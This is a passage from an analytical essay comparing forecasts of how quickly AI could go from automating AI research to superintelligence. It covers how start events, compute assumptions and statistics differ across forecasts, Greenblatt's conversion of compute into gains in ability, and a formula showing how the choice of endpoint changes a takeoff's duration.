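Davidson conceded much of this. He said the item about learning methods was essentially a catch-all for every other possible improvement and was "especially ungrounded". He had arrived at such figures by asking people with relevant knowledge to guess and having others review the guesses. He agreed that the true uncertainty was wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic takeoffs more likely. But he maintained that there was some evidence, since readers can see roughly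 where some of the estimates come from, such as the one for data. He also argued that 10 OOMs would be an enormous improvement by historical standards, and that along the way returns to research could easily fall below the level needed for acceleration.

The historical argument is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI's largest well-supported gain in training efficiency, about 2 OOMs, was for reaching a fixed level of ability with less compute. Davidson and Houlden's limits are for getting more ability from the same compute, and Davidson knew of no data on that. The reader who pointed out this difference added that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, so gains of this size do sometimes happen.

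Davidson reran the model with the upper estimate for improvement beyond human learning raised from 10 OOMs to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years in one year rose from about 15% to about 25%, and the chance of 15 years in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. The three-year forecast therefore depends mainly on the initial speed-up and *r*, for which there is some data, while the ten-year forecast also depends on a limit that nobody knows how to estimate.

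## Matching the start, the conditions and the statistic

Davidson and Houlden start timing when a company has ASARA and assume it gets no more chips. The AI Futures Project starts at the Automated Coder (AC) and assumes the company's stock of chips grows. Even if both used the same definition of superintelligence, their results could differ by a year or more, and a reader might wrongly attribute the difference to their definitions. It is therefore safer to match the start events, the conditions and the statistics before converting one endpoint into another.

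### Putting the start events in order

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the part of AI 2027 that covers this period, measures from the Superhuman Coder (SC). An AI counts as an SC only if the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of it as the company has researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The group later switched to the less demanding AC. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains the difference as a choice between workforces, in which an AC only has to match the company's present coders, while an SC has to match 30 copies of each of them, all working 30 times as fast.

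The definitions therefore imply that an SC provides about 900 times as much coding labour as an AC. The real gap is probably much smaller, because an AI that has just mastered the last coding task would already be far better than people at most of the others. In the AI Futures Model's median case, AI speeds up coding 32-fold when AC arrives. The AI Futures Project expects the true figure to be a little lower, and Kokotajlo's estimate is 20-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed about 100-fold for SC. Compared with AC, the project now calls SC "similar but somewhat stronger".

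Davidson and Houlden place ASARA below AI 2027's Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The two are equally fast and numerous, but every copy of the SAR is as able as the best human researcher, and Davidson and Houlden expect one such researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. They think ASARA is probably closer to SC. The forecast speed-ups support this. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected software progress to be 5 times as fast with SC and 25 times as fast with SAR, while Davidson and Houlden's median for ASARA is 8 times. This is only a rough check because the baselines differ. However, Davidson and Houlden also describe their starting systems as matching top human experts in all parts of AI research, which sounds more like SAR.

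No source compares ASARA directly with AC, but ASARA should come later because it replaces all researchers, including the coders. Davidson's start event, AI that can do 20% of tasks, probably comes earliest. That order is fairly clear for tasks in AI research, because Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026, by the company's own index, when the AI Futures Project still expected AC to be in the future. The order is less clear for tasks across the whole economy, because AI could take over all coding while still poor at most other jobs.

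The likely order is therefore 20% of research tasks, then AC, then SC and ASARA close together, then AI 2027's SAR. Some of these could coincide. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR, because coding might be the last skill AI needed.

### What a change of start is worth

The next table shows roughly how much shorter a takeoff is when measured from a milestone after AC. The figures come from the AI Futures Model and the forecasts its makers based on it.

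| New start | Months removed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SC | 8 to 12 | Rough calculations, explained below |
| SAR | about 12 | Gap between Kokotajlo's median dates in December 2025 |
| TED-AI, equal to top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | about 15 | Lifland's median duration |

The lower figure for SC uses Kokotajlo's estimate that the coding speed-up, minus 1, doubles every five months. Going from the model's 32-fold speed-up to 100-fold takes 1.7 doublings, or about eight months. (Starting from Kokotajlo's own figure of 20-fold takes 2.4 doublings, or about 12 months.) The higher figure uses Lifland's results from December 2025, which put AC in late 2030 and SC in December 2031. The AC date is a median over many simulations and the SC date comes from a single run with median inputs, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. The rows also rest on different people's estimates,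 so subtracting one from another is not meaningful.

A year is a large part of these takeoffs. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the time from AC to superintelligence was then about 18 months. If he had measured from SAR instead, he might have reported about six months while holding the same views.

AI 2027 put less time between its milestones. Assuming SC in March 2027, its median dates were July 2027 for SAR and April 2028 for superintelligence. Measuring from SAR would cut the 13-month takeoff by about four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people working without AI would typically need four years to get from SC to SAR, if the first SC wasn't already a SAR. They divided that time by an AI speed-up that rises from 5x to 25x along the way. In their simulations, this step took no time in 15% of cases and more than 11 months in 10%, so the four-month correction is uncertain even though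 it comes from the forecasters' own model.

Some forecasts don't define the start of takeoff precisely enough to correct for differences in it. METR uses "takeoff" for the time from SAR to superintelligence and beyond, but its own model doesn't treat research taste separately, so the date it produces could be for either AC or SAR. Anyone who adds a takeoff duration to that date has to choose between them.

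### Fixed or growing compute

Forecasters treat compute in three ways. Davidson and Houlden hold it fixed after ASARA, and Kokotajlo and Lifland did the same after SC in AI 2027. In the AI Futures Model, it grows along a path set in advance. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, AI also speeds up research on chips, so compute grows faster as AI improves.

Holding compute fixed mainly affects slow takeoffs. If better software leads to ever faster progress, superintelligence arrives before a company could add many new chips. If that feedback fades, a company with no new chips may hardly progress at all. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence therefore ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100, even though their median was April 2028.

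The AI Futures Model gives less weight to both extremes, which its makers attribute to growing compute. Its median takeoff is still slower than AI 2027's, mainly because its makers now expect AI's research taste to improve more slowly. A reader who compared only the medians and compute assumptions could mistakenly conclude that more compute slows takeoff.

The duration of takeoff also depends on when it starts. The AI Futures Model assumes that growth in compute slows considerably in the 2030s, so new chips speed up a later takeoff less. When one user changed an input that governs how quickly AI learns to do longer coding tasks, the time from AC to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. A modeller suspected that the input mattered mostly because it delayed AC. He moved AC to around the start of 2040 in two different ways, and takeoff lasted four years and two months both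 times.

Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. He suspects a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because a vast stock of chips would have piled up by the time AI could use it to improve itself. Either way, two forecasts of the time from AC to superintelligence may describe different situations if one puts AC in 2028 and the other in 2040.

### Chip research, the wider economy and deliberate delay

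The AI Futures Model accounts for growth in the chip supply but leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. It also leaves out automation of the wider economy, which could speed up building factories and power plants. Lifland expects these omissions to matter most when software feedback is weak, since otherwise superintelligence arrives before factories can increase production.

Brendan Halstead, the third modeller, thinks that including AI's help with chips would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. So in his summer 2026 forecast of the time from AC to TED-AI, he gave each simulation a maximum length, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also worried about unknown delays, so he gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months. These limits are guesses, but they show how much an omitted condition can matter,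 since a takeoff that lasted 20 years in the model had a 50% chance of being cut to five years or less.

Almost all these forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In summer 2026, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for delays other than a deliberate slowdown, although some of the forecasters had assumed none. Any apparent change between its older and newer forecasts may therefore come partly from this clarification.

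A deliberate slowdown could matter more than any other difference in this section. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course of action, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030, so quoting 2040 as the group's forecast would overstate it by ten years.

### Model output or personal judgement

Modellers often publish both their model's output and their own forecast, which adjusts for what the model leaves out. The two can differ widely. With Lifland's inputs in December 2025, the model's median time from AC to superintelligence was about five years, but his own median was two years.

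The two answers can also differ in opposite directions at the two ends of the interval. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that Lifland's median for AC was about 1.5 years later than the model's, while his median for TED-AI was 1.5 years earlier, so his two medians were about three years closer together than the model's. Combining the model's AC date with Lifland's TED-AI date, or the reverse, would give an interval that matches neither forecast.

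The project wrote that post because several newspapers had confused its statistics. AI 2027 was set in one of the years its writers considered most likely. The *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared that year with a date from the new model, which came from a single run with every input set to its median. They also attributed the new date to Kokotajlo, although the inputs were Lifland's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved from 2028 to late 2030.

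Even for a single forecaster, the gap between two median dates can differ from the median time between the events. Lifland told AXRP that his median dates for AC and TED-AI were three years apart, but that his median duration between them was only about 1.25 years. Three equally likely cases show how this can happen.

| Case | Start | Duration | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 |
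| B | 2030 | 6 years | 2036 |
| C | 2034 | 1 year | 2035 |

The median start is 2030 and the median end is 2035, but the median duration is one year. The two median dates come from different cases, and the five years between them isn't the length of takeoff in any of the three cases. A duration calculated from two published median dates is therefore a poor substitute for one that the forecaster calculated run by run.

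Changes in forecast dates are also weak evidence of changes in takeoff duration. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's median for AC moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and his median for TED-AI moved by about the same amount, so he expected takeoff to start sooner but not necessarily to go faster.

### Runs that never arrive

In some simulations, AI never reaches the endpoint. For example, AI never reaches the endpoint of ten years of progress in 40% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations. A modeller can count these runs as infinitely long or leave them out, and the choice can change the median a great deal.

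Suppose a model produces 100 runs, and AI never reaches superintelligence in 40 of them.

| Years since the start | Runs that have reached superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 |
| Any later time | 60 |

Suppose 60 of 100 simulation runs reach superintelligence, the 30th after two years and the 50th after ten. The median is ten years over all 100 runs but two years over the 60 that reach it, so two modellers could report different medians from the same simulations.

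If a share *s* of runs arrive, the median over all runs is the time by which a fraction 0.5/*s* of the arriving runs have finished. At *s* = 0.6 this fraction is 83%, so the median falls well into the slower arriving runs. If *s* is below 0.5, the median over all runs doesn't exist, although the median over arriving runs might still be a few months. Even a single run that never arrives makes the average over all runs infinite.

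Using the cumulative chance avoids most of these problems. "30% within two years and 50% within ten" is enough to compare the invented model with another, provided that both count every run that reaches the start event. The comparison also doesn't require deciding whether a run has stalled permanently or would have arrived after the simulation stopped.

Modellers can also select simulations by the date they reach SC. AI 2027's 13-month takeoff assumed SC in March 2027, so a fair comparison with it would use only simulations that reach SC in 2027. In the AI Futures Model, an early SC tends to go with a fast takeoff, partly because some inputs speed up progress both before and after SC. Improvements in research taste alone would make progress accelerate at least as sharply as in AI 2027 in 17% of all the model's simulations, but in 35% of those that reach SC in 2027.

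### A checklist

Forecasts can still be compared if one of these details is missing, as long as the result is given as a range. For instance, if a forecast might start at either AC or SAR, the range would allow for a difference of about a year, based on Kokotajlo's figures.

| Check | Sign that someone skipped it |
|---|---|
| Which start event, and whose definition? | The duration runs "from AGI" or "from SAR" with no author named |
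| What happens to compute, and does AI help make chips? | A result for software alone stands beside one from the Full Takeoff Model, with no mention of chips |
| When does takeoff start? | A forecast that assumes SC in 2027 stands beside one that covers all start dates |
| Does anyone slow development down? | A date from a policy scenario appears as a prediction |
| Is it a model's output or a person's judgement? | One number represents a whole team |
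| Did the forecaster calculate the duration directly? | The duration equals the gap between two headline years |
| Which runs does the median cover? | The median comes without the share of runs that reach the endpoint |

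## Converting compute and years of progress into distance above the best humans

Two forecasts can share a start event, conditions and a statistic but measure their endpoints in different units. Comparing a forecast of six orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute with a forecast of superintelligence requires an estimate of how far six OOMs would take AI beyond the best humans. Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed attempt in a June 2025 post for Redwood Research. He calls the post more speculative and confusing than his usual work, but other forecasters, including Davidson and Houlden, have used its numbers.

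### What one order of magnitude buys

Better software can make AI cheaper to run, faster or more able, and a company can trade these against each other. Greenblatt assumes a split he thinks is realistic, in which each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute gives a company 3 times as many copies of its AI, 1.25 times the speed, and a 20-fold improvement in the AI's rank among human professionals. One OOM would take an AI from the level of the 2,000th-best software engineer to that of the 100th best. Once an AI equals the best engineer alive, the next OOM would make it as good as the best engineer among the populations of 20 Earths.

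He also offers a second version, which he prefers overall. It keeps the gains in copies and speed but replaces the 20-fold gain in rank with 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of ability within the profession.

Both versions describe the gains that better software brings to AI that can already automate AI research. Greenblatt expects smaller gains in ability for less capable AI. A company that cared only about ability could do only slightly better, perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM, because many discoveries make the AI cheaper or faster without making it more capable.

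The table applies this to his median forecast of six OOMs in the first year after full automation, with his rounding.

| | At full automation | Six OOMs later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed | 50 times human | 200 times human |
| Equivalent number of workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Rank in AI research | 10th-best person | best person from 10 million Earths |
| Rank in other research | 100th-best person | best person from 1 million Earths |
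| SDs in AI research | 0.5 below the best person | 6.7 above |
| SDs in other research | 1 below the best person | 6.2 above |

Greenblatt gets the starting speed of 50 by multiplying several guesses: 5 for faster thinking, 3 for working around the clock, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for switching between cheap and expensive models as the work requires. The product is 60, which he rounds down.

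### Why rank and SDs diverge

On a bell curve, a gain of 1.2 SDs improves rank 20-fold only for someone who starts about 1.5 SDs above the median, moving them from the top 7% to the top 0.35%. For someone who starts further above the median, the same gain improves rank by a much larger factor.

| Starting point | Gain in rank from 1.2 SDs |
|---|---|
| 1.5 SDs above the median | about 20 times |
| 5 SDs, roughly the best of 2 million people | about 1,000 times |
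| 9.8 SDs | about 300,000 times |

The rank and SD versions differ because a bell curve thins out faster and faster. Let *x* be the number of OOMs gained and *a* a constant. In the rank version, the share of people who would still beat the AI shrinks like 10^(−*ax*), so each OOM divides it by the same factor. In the SD version, it shrinks roughly like 10^(−(*ax*)²), so each OOM divides it by a larger factor than the last.

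In a profession of 2 million people, the best member is about 5 SDs above the median. After six OOMs, the SD version puts the AI about 11 SDs above the median in most research fields, which is 6 SDs above the best human. The rank version puts it level with the best person across a million such professions, who is about 7 SDs above the median and so only 2 SDs above the best human.

Greenblatt supports the SD version with an example from the board game Go. He guesses that the best Go program anyone could now train with 10²⁵ operations would be 3 to 8 OOMs past the point where AI first beats the best human, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the rank version, a program would be level with the best player from only 8,000 Earths after three OOMs, and would need seven to reach the best from a billion. The example therefore counts against the rank version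 across most of Greenblatt's 3 to 8 OOM range, but not at the top of it.

Greenblatt thinks rank is more accurate near the top of the human range, because SDs predict faster progress there than AI has historically made. He also suspects that human ability tops out somewhere between 7 and 9 SDs above the median, in which case no number of Earths would produce a person at 11. Measuring in SDs therefore requires assuming that whatever makes some people better than others can keep increasing in AI beyond the human limit.

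### The evidence for 1.2 SDs

Greenblatt draws on four comparisons.

| Comparison | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in contests | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero learning Go | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 6 |

For the exams, he converted each model's percentile among human candidates into SDs and compared them. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 SDs on the LSAT (the American law school admissions test), 0.5 on the SAT, and 1.9 on an advanced calculus exam. He puts the typical gap at around 1 SD. He estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, which implies a gain of 0.7 to 1 SD per OOM.

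The estimate from OpenAI's first reasoning models is similar. On Codeforces programming contests and the AIME, an American mathematics competition, o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds a similar ratio plausible for the step from o1-preview to o1. The extra compute went into reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Greenblatt has since suggested that these figures may be too low, because scaling up all the training stages together would probably work better.

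Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to slightly above the best. That is 1.9 standard deviations (SDs) for less than three times the training, or around 4 SDs per order of magnitude. Greenblatt gives two reasons to distrust the 4 SD figure. Comparing two moments in one run can make progress look faster than comparing two separately trained programs. AlphaGo Zero also searches through possible moves while it plays, and he thinks the rate might be closer to 1 SD without that search.

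The figures for brains start from the correlation between brain size and IQ. A person whose brain is 1 SD larger than average, about 12% by volume, scores about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. Growing by 12% about 20 times makes a brain ten times as large, which implies a gain of 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs. But a larger AI model also needs more training data, so ten times the compute can train a model only about three times as large, which halves the estimate to 3 SDs. Age and genes may affect brain size and intelligence separately, which would make the correlation misleading. No one's brain is anywhere near 20 SDs larger than average, so this estimate also extrapolates even further than the other three.

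Greenblatt gives the brain comparison little weight, but it helps pull his estimate above 1, to "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". The two comparisons involving language models both give about 1, while the higher rates come from a board game and from anatomy. A range of 1 to 1.2 therefore seems best, with 2 to 4 used to test how much the answer could change.

All four comparisons use SDs among exam candidates, contestants, Go players or the general public, but the conversion needs SDs among members of a profession. If AI researchers differ from each other less than exam candidates do, a gain of 1 SD on an exam could correspond to more than 1 SD among researchers. Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes populations but doubts that this matters much compared with his other sources of error.

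### The cost of "twice the gap"

If the gap between the median professional and the best human is *g* SDs and each OOM adds *k* SDs, an AI that already equals the best human will pass the AI Futures Project's test for superintelligence (ASI) after another

2*g* / *k* OOMs.

The table gives the result for two values of *g*. A value of 3 corresponds to the best of about a thousand people, and 5 corresponds to the best of a few million.

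| SDs per OOM | OOMs needed if the best human is at 3 SDs | OOMs needed if the best human is at 5 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.7 |

At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM, the test requires 5 or 8.3 OOMs, or about four or seven years of progress at the recent pace, by his count. The second column is probably more relevant to ASI, whose reference group numbers in the millions. The first is closer to the test for a Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR), whose reference group is one company's staff.

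Endpoints stated in compute and endpoints stated in SDs can therefore be converted into each other, but only roughly. The compute required ranges from 1 to 10 OOMs across the table, and from 5 to 10 OOMs if the rate is between 1 and 1.2. Subjects where AI is weaker could raise the requirement further.

Software alone may also be unable to meet the higher requirements, because about 23% of Davidson and Houlden's range for the limits of software is below 8.3 OOMs.

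The AI in Greenblatt's own six-OOM case fails the stricter version of the test. It ends about 6 SDs above the best human in most research fields. If the best human is at 5 SDs, the AI would need to be 10 SDs above that person, which would take about three more OOMs. Yet there would be 20 million copies of it, each working 200 times as fast as a person, and Greenblatt expects them to outcompete the whole world at cognitive work. He gives them about a 50% chance of achieving technological progress within a year that is as transformative as an extreme form of atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom). This AI would very probably count as superintelligent under the Google DeepMind group's definition, which allows for copies.

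The practical value of a given number of SDs also varies by field. Greenblatt points out that in some fields an AI 6 SDs above the best person might not do much better work than that person. He sees no sign of this in AI research, where the best researchers seem far more productive than the median, but that evidence covers only the human range.

### Which gap Davidson and Houlden used

Davidson and Houlden cite Greenblatt's conversion to show how dramatic six years of progress would be, which they count as a million-fold increase in effective compute. Their example starts with 30,000 AIs that match top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It ends with 30 million AIs, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person and exceeding the top expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one.

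That seems to comfortably pass the "twice the gap" test, but a footnote explains that they used the rank version and that their median expert is a technical employee of a leading AI company, whom they assume to be about the 1,000th best in the world. The gap between the median and the top is then three OOMs of rank. Greenblatt's six OOMs of compute yield eight OOMs of rank, which is about 2.7 times that gap.

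Other definitions of the gap give different multiples for the same six OOMs. The last three rows use 1.2 SDs per OOM, or 7.2 SDs in total, and a field of 2 million people.

| Gap between median and top | Size of gap | Gaps covered by six OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000th best to best, by rank | 3 OOMs of rank | 2.7 |
| 1,000th best to best, by SDs | 1.6 SDs | 4.5 |
| Median employee of an AI company to its best few | 3 SDs | 2.4 |
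| Median of the whole field to its best | 5 SDs | 1.4 |

The third row comes from one of Greenblatt's examples, in which the median employee is 1.5 SDs above the field's median. That employee ranks about 130,000th in the world, while Davidson and Houlden's ranks 1,000th. An AI that started level with the top expert would end more than two gaps above that expert under the first three definitions, but not under the last, which is the closest to the ASI test.

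Davidson and Houlden also estimate the distance to a SIAR this way. Going from ASARA to the top human expert is about a 100-fold gain in rank, and two further gaps of 1,000-fold each multiply that by a million. They convert the total, 100 million-fold, into six OOMs, or six years of progress. Measured in SDs, the same steps total about 4.2, which converts to only 3.5 OOMs. Their six-year figure therefore depends heavily on using rank, the version that Greenblatt considers too slow above the human range.

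### Counting gaps instead of compute

Greenblatt also describes a method that uses the time AI takes to cross the human range instead of a rate of SDs per OOM. Suppose AI takes two years, at the old pace of progress, to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers. If the first year after full automation then brings five years of progress at that pace, AI will cross 5/2 = 2.5 more gaps of the same size. At 3 SDs per gap, that is 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 he gets from compute.

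The agreement is mildly reassuring, but he assumed the two years for the example. A forecaster who thought the crossing would take four years would get half as many gaps.

The method must also correct for any help that AI was already giving. In a second example, AI reaches the level of the median employee at the start of 2027 and fully automates research at the start of 2028, and progress during 2027 runs at three times the old pace. Crossing the gap therefore took three years of progress at the old pace, though only one calendar year passed. Five more years of progress would cover 1.7 gaps, or about 5 SDs. Without the correction, a forecaster would divide five by one and predict five gaps.

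This method lets forecasters apply the "twice the gap" test without knowing how many SDs the gap contains. If one gap took two years of progress, twice the gap should take four, assuming only that some measure of ability keeps rising at the same rate beyond the human range. The main weakness is that forecasters can't measure the rate until AI has crossed that range. Greenblatt also warns that AI's strengths and weaknesses may differ so much from people's that progress from one employee's level to another's isn't a natural measure.

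### How long people alone would need

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a similar idea but measured the distances in years of human work. They imagined that researchers had to get from one milestone to the next with no AI help, new colleagues, or new chips.

| Step | Median time for humans alone | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder (SC) to Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 4 years, if the SC isn't already a SAR | 1.5 to 10 years |
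| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years |

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the 19 years by assuming that each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies the value of an AI's work by a fixed factor. They measure "twice the gap" on a logarithmic scale, so crossing it takes twice as many doublings as crossing the gap. They suppose that the world has done 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI equals a company's median researcher, and 15 years' worth when it equals the best. Crossing the gap therefore multiplies the total by 1.5. Crossing twice the gap from there multiplies it by 1.5², which takes the total from 15 to about 34 and requires 19 more years.

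Small changes to the first gap have large effects on the second. If getting from the median researcher to the best took 10 years instead of five, the total would have doubled from 10 to 20. It would then have to quadruple to 80, which would take 60 years instead of 19. If the first gap took only one year, the second would take 2.3 years. Most of the wide range in the table comes from not knowing how long the first gap takes to cross.

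For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that ASI is one and a half times as far beyond SIAR as SIAR is beyond SAR. Part of that distance comes from comparing AI with a whole field instead of one company, and part from extending its ability to every other kind of cognitive work. They think the upper end of their range, a million years, is probably too high. For the earlier step from SAR to SIAR, three forecasters at FutureSearch gave a median of 11.5 years, with a range of 1.75 to 27. Their median is fairly close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19 years, but the top of their range is only a fourteenth as high.

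The years in the table are a different unit from years of progress. Davidson and Houlden put the distance from ASARA to SIAR at six years of progress, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians for SC to SIAR, a similar distance, add up to 23 years of human work. The two groups may disagree less than this suggests, because a year of progress includes the usual growth in staff and chips, which a year in the table leaves out. Going from SAR to SIAR requires 1.2 doublings of total research. A fixed group of people would take 19 years for this, but a workforce growing fast enough to double the total every two years would take about 2.3 years.

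### A cross-check on the pace of research

Davidson compared two estimates of how much a tenfold increase in effective training compute speeds up research by making AI more capable. The inputs to his model with Houlden imply that the increase makes progress 4 times as fast. His second estimate, based on Greenblatt's conversion and a survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland, is 2.2 times.

In the survey, eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared a company whose researchers were all as good as its best with one whose researchers were all at its median. Their median answer was that the first would make progress 6.25 times as fast. Under the rank version, the gap is 2.3 OOMs if the best researcher ranks 1,000 times as high as the median one. Spreading the gain evenly over those OOMs gives a factor of 6.25^(1/2.3), or about 2.2, per OOM.

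Davidson first got 1.5 because he used the survey's figure for replacing a company's actual staff, some of whom are already excellent, with copies of the best. A reader pointed out that he needed the gain over a company of median researchers.

Over six OOMs, a gain of 2.2 times per OOM makes research about 110 times as fast, while 4 times per OOM makes it about 4,000 times as fast. Greenblatt's split explains some of the difference, since it assigns part of each OOM to copies and speed, which the survey question leaves out. The choice between rank and SDs could explain all of it. The gap from the 1,000th-best researcher to the best is 1.6 SDs, which takes 1.3 OOMs to cross, and the same survey answer then gives almost exactly 4 times per OOM. That match may be a coincidence, since using Greenblatt's 3-SD gap instead gives 2.1.

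### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a common scale

Each of these conversions relies on a guess about where humans fall on a scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index at least starts from benchmark results. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. Dividing that growth by Greenblatt's 1.2 OOMs a year gives 12.5 points per OOM, or about 10 points per SD. On these figures, an AI would meet the ASI test 60 to 100 points above the score at which it matched the best human.

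A shared index would settle some disputes over units. Forecasters who disagree about how much effective compute a year of progress represents could look up how many points the leading models gained in that year. If each forecaster also named the scores at which takeoff starts and ends, readers could compare their endpoints without knowing how many SDs each forecaster assumes per OOM.

The index can't yet do this for superintelligence. It has no agreed marks for the median professional or the best human, and without them nobody can measure the gap that the test doubles. Benchmarks also cover only some of the work that matters. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, warns that the trends forecasters extrapolate rely heavily on what is easy to measure, rather than on how close AI is to doing AI research. A model could gain 20 points from mathematics and programming while its judgement about which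 experiments to run hardly improved. Once models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, it can't show which model is better, so measuring a score 60 points above the best human would require tests that don't exist yet.

Extending the index's past relationships to that level also gives impossible results. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading AI developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. Another 60 points would multiply it by 10,000, from the roughly $20 billion a year that the project cited at the end of 2025 to $200 trillion, about twice the world's output. The relationship between points and revenue must therefore stop holding before that level, and the one between points and SDs might too.

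For now, the index is more useful within the human range. Researchers could record the leading score when AI equals a company's median researcher, and again when it equals the best. The difference would be a measured version of Greenblatt's gap, and it would not need correcting for how fast AI was speeding up its own development at the time. If the two scores were 20 points apart, a SIAR would be 40 points above the second, provided a point still represented the same gain in research ability.

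## How much the choice of endpoint changes the duration

Greenblatt's evidence from language models suggests that an AI equal to the best human needs another 5 to 10 OOMs of effective compute to count as superintelligent. The difference between 5 and 10 OOMs may hardly affect the length of takeoff if AI is improving fast enough by then to cover the extra 5 in days. If progress is slowing, the extra 5 could take longer than everything before them.

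Changing only the endpoint in one model, while keeping its start event and all its inputs the same, shows how much the definition of superintelligence affects the duration. Comparing two published forecasts can't isolate this effect, because their predicted rates of AI improvement usually differ too.

### A rule for moving the endpoint

Suppose some measure of progress takes a time T to double, and each later doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before. The doublings then take T, *b*T, *b*²T and so on, and N of them take

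D = T(1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^(N−1))

Multiplying both sides by *b* gives *b*D = T(*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^N). Subtracting this from the first line cancels every term except the first and the last, which leaves D − *b*D = T(1 − *b*^N), so

D = T(1 − *b*^N) / (1 − *b*).

If *b* is exactly 1, every doubling takes T and the total is simply NT.

| *b* | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Added by doubling the distance |
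|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00T | 2.00T | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3.24T | 3.33T | 3% |
| 0.9 | 6.5T | 8.8T | 35% |
| 1 | 10T | 20T | 100% |
| 1.1 | 16T | 57T | 259% |
| 1.2 | 26T | 187T | 619% |

AI 2027's median inputs correspond to a *b* of about 0.7, meaning each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings would take 9.7 months and twenty would take ten months, so doubling the distance to superintelligence would add only about eight days. Lifland's median inputs to the AI Futures Model in December 2025 gave a *b* of 1.2 from research taste alone. With the same three-month start, ten doublings would take six and a half years and twenty would take 47 years.

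The last column is *b*^N as a percentage, so the effect also depends on how far away the first endpoint is. Some real endpoints are only a few doublings from the start. For example, under Lifland's later estimate that the best researcher has four times the median researcher's taste, going from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to a Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) requires 16 times the taste, or four doublings. Doubling that distance adds 24% to the duration if *b* is 0.7, and 207% if it is 1.2. The definition can therefore make a noticeable difference even in a strongly accelerating takeoff if the endpoint is close.

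By the same rule, the start event needs more careful checking in a fast takeoff and the endpoint in a slow one, because a mismatch there changes the duration more. If *b* is 0.7, the first three of ten doublings take 68% of the time and the last three take only 6%. If *b* is 1.2, the first three take 14% and the last three take half.

### Where *b* comes from

In the AI Futures Model, *b* follows from the two numbers that decide whether better research taste makes progress accelerate. Hold chips and coding labour fixed, and let S be the efficiency of AI software. Taste grows in proportion to S^*m*, while the difficulty of finding the next improvement grows in proportion to S^β. The growth rate of software is therefore proportional to S^(*m* − β). Taste doubles once for every 1/*m* doublings of software, and over that stretch the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(1 − β/*m*). The next doubling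 of taste takes the inverse of that factor times as long:

*b* = 2^(β/*m* − 1)

The lowest possible value of *b* is 0.5, which requires that new ideas get no harder to find (β = 0). Takeoff could then cover any number of doublings in less than 2T. Only 38% of Lifland's December 2025 simulations had a *b* below 1, so considering research taste alone, the choice of endpoint matters a lot in most of them.

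AI 2027's model used a simpler formula for *b*, 2^(1/*r* − 1), where *r* measures the returns to software research. It set *r* to 2.77 in one part of takeoff and 1.56 in another, which makes *b* 0.64 and 0.78. Most of the difference between these values and 1.2 comes from the newer model's lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

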